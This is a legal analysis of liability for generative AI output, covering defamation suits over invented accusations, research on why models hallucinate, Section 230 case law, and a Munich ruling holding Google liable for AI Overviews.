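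Carelessness is not enough for this offense, but consciously accepting the risk can be. A provider with state-of-the-art safeguards is therefore unlikely to be guilty, while weak or missing safeguards may be evidence that it accepted the risk. If users download the model, the safeguards must be up to date at the moment of download, because the provider loses control afterward. If the model runs on the provider's computers, they must be up to date at every request. When another company has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last.

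Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also argue that terms forbidding such images don't protect the provider, and may even show that it foresaw and accepted the risk. The first claim is convincing. The second would be unfair if a court relied on the ban alone, since nearly every careful provider bans this material and would look guilty for doing so. It makes sense when a provider does nothing to enforce its ban.

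Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the FSU shooting on a similar theory. Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime can be guilty as a principal, and Uthmeier said that prosecutors would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. Because ChatGPT isn't a person, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI, or the company itself, had the necessary intent, which is much harder than showing that ChatGPT's answers were harmful.

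### Users who pass on a false answer

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, submitted a court brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge in 2023 that he could not have imagined it would do that. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson compares him with a hypothetical elderly blogger who unknowingly relies on AI, publishes an invented scandal and faces defamation suits.

Under US law, a person who repeats a libel can be as liable as the person who first made it. A private individual who sues generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The blogger might therefore be liable to a neighbor but not to a senator. Section 230 protects users as well as services, so the blogger might also argue that someone else provided the content.

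Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" that would protect users from liability for accidental misuse of AI, but not for reckless or intentional misuse. The shield would encourage people to use the technology and give companies a reason to catch careless uses themselves. But if the developer also has a defense, the person in the invented scandal might have nobody to sue. Checking is often quick; for example, a lawyer can look up a case in a minute. Each year it also becomes less reasonable to claim never to have heard of chatbots making things up. A better rule would require more care from professionals, and from anyone publishing a serious accusation, than from someone repeating a wrong date to a friend.

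A user's carelessness alone does not relieve the developer of responsibility. People predictably repeat what a chatbot tells them, so an ordinary failure to check is rarely a superseding cause. A lawyer's failure to check is more likely to be one, because the developer can reasonably expect lawyers to read the cases they cite.

### What terms of service can shift

Terms of service are a contract between the company and the user. They can let the company close an account, sue a user who breaks the rules, as xAI did with Harwood, or require a business customer to reimburse it for certain claims. They can also set where disputes are heard. In August 2026 xAI was suing Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in Texas for breaking its terms by suing it in New York (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

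These clauses bind the user only if the company gave proper notice of them. A California judge ruled in August that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give it (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). In October another judge refused to send a dispute over subscription charges to private arbitration for the same reason (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration*, 2026). Courts have been more willing to enforce X's own terms. In the class action over the images, xAI said that three judges in the district had already enforced X's Texas clause, and that the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on an update notice. One plaintiff had opened his account in 2009, under terms with no clause binding him to later changes. Law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms and that the design of the screen matters a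 great deal.

Even valid terms of service give a company only limited protection. In most US states a minor can cancel a contract, and courts are reluctant to enforce clauses that excuse a company for physical injuries from a defective product. A clause that forbids dangerous uses may be evidence that the user knew the rules, but it doesn't make a predictable use unforeseeable.

A company's terms with its users, like NEDA's contract with Cass, also don't bind outsiders, such as the woman whose father altered her childhood pictures or a student shot by a stranger who had been using ChatGPT. The company may be entitled to recover from the user what it pays these outsiders, but most users could not repay a large award, so the company would usually bear the loss.

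## False statements that no person wrote

Sometimes a model answers an ordinary question with a new, harmful accusation that appears in no script, source or prompt. The developer and deployer are then the only likely defendants. Liability for defamation, a false statement that damages a reputation, usually depends on what the speaker knew, but in these cases no person knew about the statement until a user read it.

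### Why models invent facts

Kalai, the lead researcher on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), asked a leading open model for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper explains that a model learns to spell because the same patterns recur across its training data, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday has learned the format of a birthday but not the correct date.

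They prove that this causes errors even if every training document is true. Their proof uses a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and the model counts as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They show that, roughly,

rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudging statements in the test

A model that can't tell the right birthday from the wrong ones will often produce a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about a small company or a local official are often just as rare in the data.

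A finished product could still avoid inventing facts, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent any. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining problem on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a model that is only 10% sure does better by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would improve the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests therefore reward guessing.

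Developers can also lower the rate more directly, by using human feedback to discourage common misconceptions or by having software ask the model related questions and look for inconsistent answers. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training a finished model on new facts first lowered the rate of invention and later raised it. Retrieval helps when it finds a good page, but their analysis also applies to systems that search.

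Researchers and courts mean different things by a false answer. *Innovation* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's earlier mathematical framework, in which a statement counts as a hallucination if it falls outside the documents the model is learning to imitate, whether or not it is true. A model that accurately repeats a rumor from those documents is not hallucinating in this sense, but its output may still be libelous.

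Other false answers are partly based on real documents. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the system allegedly merged information about two people with similar names. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes two suits from 2026 that allege AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents. Those two resemble ordinary libel suits against newspapers, because a court can compare the summary with the document.

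### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

AI companies often argue that their disclaimers keep an answer from being a statement of fact. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google for defamation after its AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder, apparently confusing him with the suspected killer in the same story. In January 2026 Google told the court that ordinary users would not take the Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge let part of the case proceed in September, finding that the parties disputed whether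 a disclaimer had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

In *The First Stab Theory*, law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the best case for immunity may be that an AI answer is a useful first step in research, which the reader can then check. But he argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know it may well be wrong. A gossip columnist, for example, could not escape liability by noting that some of the stories might be false. The case for immunity is also weaker when a company puts the answer above the search results, because many people will read no further.

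It is harder to prove that someone else received a chatbot's statement than a newspaper's, because a chatbot composes each answer anew. A claimant who finds an accusation by asking about himself has not shown that anyone else saw it. The company's logs could show whether anyone did. Without them, an investigator could estimate how often the accusation appears by asking the same system ordinary questions many times. If it appeared in one answer in ten and 500 other people had asked, about 50 of them would have received it, and the chance that none did would be negligible.

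Harm is often difficult to trace to an answer that only one person saw. Some states let a jury presume harm from especially serious accusations, such as that someone committed a crime. The Constitution limits this presumption on matters of public concern, so a claimant is much safer showing a specific loss, such as a customer who left or an employer who withdrew an offer.

Fault is the hardest element to prove, especially for a public figure, who must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true (*actual malice*). If the defendant is an organization, the people responsible for the publication must have had this state of mind. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor, but normally nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does. The program's own "knowledge" doesn't count because the program is not a person. A claimant can argue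 that the staff knew the system invented things in general, as Mark Walters did, or that someone had told them about these particular falsehoods, as Robby Starbuck does.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT replied that it could not open his link. After he asked several more times, it said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it called the group's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzling money, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Walters was in fact a radio host and a spokesperson for the group, and the lawsuit did not accuse him of embezzlement. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and he never published it, according to the ABA Journal.

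Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. In May 2025 she granted OpenAI summary judgment, so it won without a trial. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes much of the decision.

Cason held that the answer was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen repeated disclaimers, and had learned that it could not read the document. Cason also relied on the fact that he did not believe the accusation.

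Cason held that Walters had not proved negligence either. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. She answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

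Walters also had to prove actual malice, because the judge classified him as a public figure, at least on this subject. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. That concession and his failure to prove actual malice ruled out presumed damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

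Goldman, who thought the suit was terrible, points out that no case of this kind will succeed if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI helps set the industry standard a court would judge it by. Few readers are as well placed as Riehl was to spot the mistake. The decision comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

Cason's answer on negligence is harder to rebut. Hilbert's casino comparison suggests that a company with billions of users can be nearly certain that some of them will see false accusations. That is a reason to take more care, but it doesn't show which precaution the company should have taken, and Walters never identified one.

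### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has a stronger argument on fault because he complained first. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware judge's opinion, sets out his allegations. In December 2023 he found that Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee emailed him that day and corresponded with him until February 2024, when she told him that she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned. Earlier that month, Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini.

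Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI gave between August 14 and October 17. They included false statements that people had accused him of raping a minor, that he had been criminally convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He says the AI also invented sources for its claims.

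On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the answers or in what circumstances. He had mentioned his children and colleagues, and two people who approached him about accusations they had seen. He also claimed that, according to Google's AI, 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the AI's figure while insisting that the AI constantly made things up. Adams replied that the number might be correct, and that at this stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in his favor. She thought he might later have trouble proving who the recipients were.

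Google also blamed the prompting. Its spokesperson had said publicly that a creative enough user could get misleading statements out of a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. In court, Google made a similar argument about the AI's supposed admission that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like Starbuck. Adams would not assume that manipulative prompts had produced the admission, since that would mean drawing an inference in Google's favor. It is still unclear whether leading prompts produced any of the 22 answers. If Starbuck or his staff got some of them that way, those answers show what the system could produce, but he would still have to prove that other people received them.

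Google also relied on *Walters* to argue that no reasonable reader would believe the answers, given its disclaimers. Adams noted that Delaware law requires only that a recipient would understand a statement to be defamatory, not that the recipient believe it. Nobody had shown her which disclaimers users had seen, and the Georgia court had decided that question only after both sides had gathered evidence.

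Google disputed actual malice. It said that its disclaimers showed good faith, that the complaint did not describe the contents of the letters, and that Starbuck had sent them to lawyers instead of the people responsible for the AI. It added that the earlier posts on X concerned a different product and different falsehoods. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached people who could have acted on them. She was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing the system, because managing AI is "certainly a team effort." She also thought that Bard and Gemini might share a flawed design, and that invented sources could support a finding of malice.

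Google also argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages. It thought Tennessee law should apply, and that law does not presume damages. Adams answered that emotional distress is enough in Tennessee, and that Starbuck had described fears of attacks on his family.

The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible. Google had also assumed, for this motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that. The weakest evidence she accepted was the AI's account of itself, because a model generates a figure for its users, or an explanation of its makers' motives, the same way it generates any other answer. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and the letters will matter much more. The first disputed answer came two days after the second letter, which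 may be too soon to expect a fix, but the last came more than two months after it.

### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The government had never sued Wolf River. Google's AI Overviews had cited several sources for the accusation, but the company says none of them contained it.

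Wolf River sued Google in state court in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's complaint, which describes a customer who canceled a $150,000 contract that month because of the Overviews, even after the chief executive had assured the customer that they were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated damages of $110 million to $210 million. Losses of $24.7 million equal about 165 contracts of $150,000, so Wolf River will need to connect many more cancellations to Google's answers.

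Google moved the case to federal court in June. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. He did not decide whether the Overviews were defamatory. The Volokh Conspiracy describes this as a much stronger case than some of the earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Wolf River probably needs to prove only negligence, and its customers, unlike Riehl, had no special reason to doubt what they read. It can also point to a specific precaution, checking whether the cited pages support an accusation before showing it. In a similar dispute in Germany, Google said it would appeal a Munich ruling that held it liable for false claims in AI Overviews (Foo 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

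### Liability through notice or design

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, proposes liability for companies that ignore warnings or fail to adopt reasonable safeguards. Under the first idea, which a review in Jotwell calls "notice-and-blocking," someone tells the company that its system is producing a particular false accusation. If the company doesn't block it, the people responsible can no longer say they didn't know. A website can delete a libelous post, but an AI company has to stop its system from generating the accusation again, for example by filtering the finished answer.

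The cases show how difficult it is to define what the company must block. Keene says that Google privately apologized after he complained in 2025, and that its Overviews still contained false claims about him in September 2026. But the later statements were different, including one that called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin." Starbuck's 22 answers also varied, so a filter for one sentence would be nearly useless. A more sensible rule would require the company, after a credible complaint, to block any accusation of serious wrongdoing by that person unless the system has found a reliable page that supports it. This would also limit abuse by people who want to hide true convictions.

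Notice comes too late for the first victims. Wolf River learned of the problem only after customers had left. Volokh's other idea, in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, addresses this by analogy with product design. A court would ask whether the company could reasonably have built its system to make fewer such errors. For example, software can check whether a quotation appears in any real document before the user sees it. Volokh acknowledges that judges and juries would have to evaluate complicated technical claims, as they already do in cases about cars, drugs and surgery.

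Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, give more weight to the ways a developer may escape liability. They examine defamation, speech that is part of a crime, and wrongful death, and find many obstacles to liability in all three. Intent is one of the main obstacles, since the model has no intent in the legal sense and its makers did not choose the words. Henderson et al. still oppose blanket immunity, and they want courts to consider which technical designs a rule would encourage.

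That concern is a problem for any rule based only on what a company knew. A company collects evidence against itself when it tests its model for false accusations or reads its users' complaints, and it can keep its defense by doing neither. A rule based on design removes much of the advantage of not knowing, because a court can ask what tests a careful company would have run. That rule fits negligence claims by private people such as Wolf River's owners. Public figures still have to prove what someone at the company knew or recklessly ignored, so a documented complaint is likely to remain their best evidence.

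Kalai and colleagues' work could help claimants prove a design claim, because it identifies a choice that developers can change. A claimant could test the same system with an instruction not to answer questions about a named person's crimes unless a retrieved page supports the answer. If false accusations nearly disappeared and most legitimate questions still got answers, the company would have difficulty arguing that the accusations were unavoidable with this technology. If the system also stopped answering ordinary questions about public officials, the company's argument would be much stronger.

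## Section 230 and other protections for companies that carry other people's content

If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not Facebook. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects Facebook from such suits. If Section 230 also covered the words a model generates, plaintiffs like Robby Starbuck and Wolf River Electric could lose their suits against Google before a court considered whether Google was at fault.

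Congress passed Section 230 in response to court decisions that left online services safer from liability if they removed nothing. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because it removed offensive posts from its message boards. Lawmakers wanted services to be able to remove some bad material without becoming liable for what they missed.

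### What the statute covers

Under Section 230(c)(1), a company that runs an "interactive computer service," such as a website or an app, may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." Users of the service get the same protection. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

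The words "in part" in Section 230 matter for AI because they mean one item can have several providers. A company isn't protected just because a user or a source contributed to the item, or even contributed most of it. It is protected only if it bears no responsibility for creating or developing the item.

Section 230 also does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, so it can't protect OpenAI from The New York Times's copyright claims. It covers only claims that treat the company as a publisher or speaker. According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), judges examine each claim separately and ask what duty the company allegedly broke. If the company could fulfill that duty only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim. Many claimants therefore sue over a product's design instead, which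 the next section covers.

### The material contribution test

The leading case on "in part" is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who needed them. Before they could use the site, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and their preferences for a roommate on the same points. The site turned the answers into profile pages and used them to decide which listings each person saw. Two fair housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

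The court held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. Roommates.com had done so by writing the questions, supplying the menu of answers and making people choose from it. The site also had a blank box for additional comments, where some users wrote discriminatory remarks. The court held that Section 230 protected the site for those remarks, because it had only invited comments and published them.

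The court contrasted the questionnaire with neutral tools such as ordinary search engines, which may help someone find a "white roommate" but work the same way for every query and add nothing to the discrimination. The court also said that a website keeps its protection when it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork," because that edit makes the sentence libelous.

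Roommates.com lost the protection but still won the case, because in 2012 the same court held that the housing laws don't apply to choosing a roommate. A claimant who defeats a Section 230 defense still has to prove the whole case, including fault where the law requires it.

Courts also disagree about how much help is material. In 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let the government proceed against EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with people who wrote programs to defeat emission controls. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, objects that all app stores work with developers to make their apps compatible. If he is right, a company can lose its protection without writing any of the content, which puts a company whose software writes all of it in a much weaker position.

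### From ranking posts to answering questions

A service that only decides the order of other people's posts has the strongest claim to protection. In 2019 the Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* that Section 230 covered algorithms that allegedly recommended Hamas material to users, because arranging others' content is part of publishing.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's recommendation feed had shown a 10-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but the appeals court revived it, assuming the mother's allegations were true. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court opinion from that summer that described a platform's curated feed as the platform's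 own expression. The Third Circuit concluded that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, it is not information from someone else.

The weakness in treating TikTok's choice of videos as its own speech is that every publisher expresses something by its choices, and Section 230 exists to protect services that would otherwise count as publishers. What the video showed caused the girl's death, and TikTok did not make the video. Still, if choosing a stranger's video counts as a company's own speech, a generated answer certainly does. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching for it.

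Using AI to decide what to remove is closer to *Force*. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal trial judge in California dismissed a suit over moderation on X and held that the company kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The AI in that case screened users' posts and did not write anything for the public, so the ruling is little help to a chatbot company.

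Quoting a source is usually protected too. In October 2025 an Illinois judge held that Google could not be treated as the publisher of articles that appeared in searches for a man's name. Even a misleading quotation can be protected. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result showed the words "indecency with a child" next to the plaintiff's name because a list of court cases mentioned an unrelated case just before his. A federal appeals court held that shortening the text automatically did not make Google responsible for creating it.

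Section 230 does not cover words that people add to the content they repost. Two Missouri state senators reposted a false claim that a man was the gunman at the Kansas City Chiefs' victory parade, and each added a comment about immigration. In October 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the claims against them, because Section 230 did not cover the comments. Goldman doubts that one of the comments, a plea to close the border, was false or harmful by itself. But a service that puts its own sentence above a quotation, like the senators, has to defend that sentence without Section 230's protection.

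Summaries fall between quoting and writing. Suppose a news article reports that police questioned a restaurant owner about a theft and then cleared him. A summary that mentions both adds nothing unlawful, but one that leaves out the clearing resembles the deleted "not," because the omission creates the accusation. No federal appeals court has ruled on an AI summary, so judges might treat the omission as a shortened quotation, as in *O'Kroley*, or as harmful editing.

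### Advertisements that Meta's tools helped to write

The most useful American rulings on generated text so far concern fraud. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's suit over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his name and face. Forrest alleged that Meta's software had adjusted how the advertisements looked so that more people would respond to them. The judge held that whether this was enough to remove Meta's Section 230 protection was a question of fact, to be settled with evidence.

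*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on March 24, 2026, also on a motion to dismiss, went further. The plaintiffs had lost money in an investment scam and alleged that the scammers had made their advertisements with Meta's generative AI tools. Judge Richard Seeborg gave the example of scammers asking the tool for an advertisement that promised astronomical weekly returns. If the tool produced lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", he wrote, the scammers did not come up with that language, and "it was all Meta." He ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claims because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that this happened, though they have not yet proved it.

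The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the reasoning unprecedented among courts in the Ninth Circuit. They point out that courts had protected tools that made suggestions and left the choice to the advertiser. In one such case in 2009, Google's keyword tool had suggested "free ringtone" to companies advertising ringtones, some of which were not free. They argue that a generative tool is neutral by the same logic, because it works the same way for honest and dishonest customers.

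That argument has some force on the facts of *Bouck*. The advertisements were illegal because they falsely promised returns, and in the judge's example the scammers asked for that promise. Meta's software made the lie more persuasive, which may or may not be a material contribution to its illegality. The argument is much weaker when a user asks a neutral question and the model supplies the falsehood, because all of the illegality then comes from the model.

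Baran and colleagues also think it matters that the judge treated Meta as the possible creator of the advertisements and not merely as a contributor. They argue that someone who helps with another person's fraud is liable only if they knew about it, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under federal advertising law without knowing it was false. The difference affects what plaintiffs have to prove later, but a company loses Section 230 protection in either case.

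These suits depend on which facts the plaintiffs plead. The same week, a federal judge in California dismissed a similar suit against Meta, at least for now, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the advertisements (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). Victims rarely know which software a scammer used, but Meta does, so a victim can lose for not alleging a fact that only Meta knows.

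A chatbot that answers an open question has the weakest claim to protection. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about recommendations, without interpreting Section 230. During the argument, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI-written poetry or polemics would go beyond choosing and digesting content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, also said that year that it does not cover what chatbots generate. Neither statement binds a court. AI companies also seem to doubt the defense, since OpenAI did not rely on it in Mark Walters's suit.

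### Does a model only rearrange other people's information?

The best argument for protecting chatbots starts with the text of Section 230. The statute covers companies that provide software tools, including tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and tools that organize, reorganize or translate it. This fairly describes what a language model does. Everything the model generates comes from the training data, the retrieved pages and the prompt, and other people wrote nearly all of that.

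Courts have also protected material that no user wrote. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith sued over his star rating on the review site Yelp. The Ninth Circuit held that calculating the rating from customers' scores did not make Yelp its creator. Nobody at Yelp decided that the locksmith deserved a low rating, just as nobody at OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will tell a particular user. A defender of AI companies could add that a model is neutral in the *Roommates.com* sense, since the same program answers every question.

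The list of tools determines only which companies can invoke Section 230, and the information at issue must still come from someone else. An average can be only as wrong as the scores behind it, but a model can combine true statements about two people into an accusation of a crime that neither committed, and no other person has provided that accusation. The fact that nobody at the company chose the words is relevant to whether the company was careless, but it doesn't mean that someone else provided them.

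Section 230 is a defense, so the company has to prove that the information came from another provider. This is easy when the log contains a retrieved page with the same accusation. A company that blames its training data would have to identify a document, and current attribution methods are too unreliable for that. It would also have to show that the document's author "provided" the information in the statute's sense. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that this depends on whether the service could reasonably think the author had meant it for publication online. The author of a public web page probably meant that, but the author of a printed book that a developer scanned may not have.

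The argument is most persuasive when a model accurately repeats a libel from a page it has looked up. The wording may be new, but the illegality comes from the page, and the victim can sue the page's author. Protecting faithful summaries but not statements the model invents would give companies a reason to check each answer against its sources. It would also let victims of invented statements, who have no author to sue, bring a claim against the company.

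Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Its wording was broad enough to cover a forum that used AI only to translate its members' posts. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Other bills would repeal Section 230 for every kind of service. A narrower exclusion, limited to content that the service's own model generates, would match how judges already seem to read the statute and would spare victims several years of litigation over it.

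### A defense that may have to wait for trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided when a company can appeal a ruling against it on Section 230. Thousands of lawsuits claim that Facebook and Instagram are addictive by design and fail to protect young users. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others go ahead. Meta appealed before any trial, arguing that Section 230 gives it immunity from being sued at all.

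In US federal courts, a party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. An exception covers rights that a trial would destroy, such as government officials' immunity from standing trial. If a company has only a defense to liability, an appeals court can still uphold that defense after the trial by overturning the judgment.

The judges held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued. Meta relied on a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws, but the court read it as a rule that federal law overrides those state laws. When Congress has wanted to prevent suits, it has done so explicitly, as in a statute making certain people "immune from suit and liability." The court also observed that a judge can't decide a Section 230 question without examining the facts alleged in the claim,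 so the question is not separate from the rest of the case. Another federal appeals court had also held in 2016 that Section 230 does not give immunity from suit.

The digital rights group EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the text of the law, its purpose and the court's earlier decisions. Its concern is understandable, since a small forum may settle a weak case if it can't afford to go to trial. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a suit at the start, and a forum sued over a user's post will usually win at that stage. A judge can also permit an early appeal on a difficult point of law, although the judge in Meta's case refused.

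The ruling makes the judge's first decision more important for AI companies, many of which are based in California, where the ruling is binding. If a judge accepts that a chatbot may have created its answer, as Seeborg did with Meta's advertisements, the company can't ordinarily stop the case to appeal. The claimant can then demand logs, system prompts and test results.

### Europe's exemption for hosts

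The European Union also protects companies that store other people's content, but on stricter terms. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal information stored by a user if it does not know the information is illegal, or if it acts quickly to remove or block it once it knows. An American website can generally ignore a complaint about a user's post and keep its protection.

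The EU's Court of Justice has limited the exemption to services whose role is neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive. A company that takes an active part in the content, for example by helping a seller promote an offer, can lose the exemption. Losing it does not automatically make the company liable, because liability still depends mostly on national law. Courts can also order a company to stop an infringement even if the exemption protects it from damages.

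### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

The most detailed European ruling on these questions so far is a May 28, 2026, judgment by the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026). When someone typed the name of a publishing house's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam." In January 2026, the AI Overviews for that search presented the shop as a scam, described it as known for dubious business practices, and linked it and a subsidiary to other companies accused of trapping people in unwanted subscriptions. The publishers had nothing to do with those companies.

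The publishers' lawyer emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing, the Overviews had changed and now warned users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

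Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews.

The judges first considered the language of the Overviews, which answered the question in their own words, starting with "yes," instead of listing links. The Overviews arranged the material under headings that none of the sources had used, such as the features of the alleged scam, and included advice for readers on what to do about it. The judges attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google had influence over its algorithms.

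They gave the most weight to the invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of often changing names. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. Google therefore could not have been passing on what someone else had said.

Finally, the judges considered who else the publishers could sue. The owners of the linked websites could not be ordered to withdraw the accusations because they had not made them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to act on a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. The judges thought this would leave an unacceptable gap in the protection of people's and companies' reputations.

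The reasons behind the 2018 rule did not help Google either. The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines because the internet is unusable without them and because they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list. People can search the internet without AI Overviews, and Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges cited a German press-law doctrine that makes a newspaper liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An Overview is complete in itself, and the judges found nothing in these two to warn readers that the text might be unreliable. In Georgia, Judge Cason had relied on disclaimers and on what one skeptical journalist knew about ChatGPT, whereas the Munich judges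 considered ordinary readers of a search page, many of whom had not chosen to use AI.

TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that Overviews now end with a small gray note that AI responses may include mistakes, and suggests putting a prominent one at the top instead. The firm worries that if providers are liable without prior warning, they could only be safe by avoiding negative statements about anyone, and that search would be much less useful if it couldn't tell users about real scams. But in this case, comparing the summary with its sources could have caught the mistake, because the sources did not mention the connection. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained.

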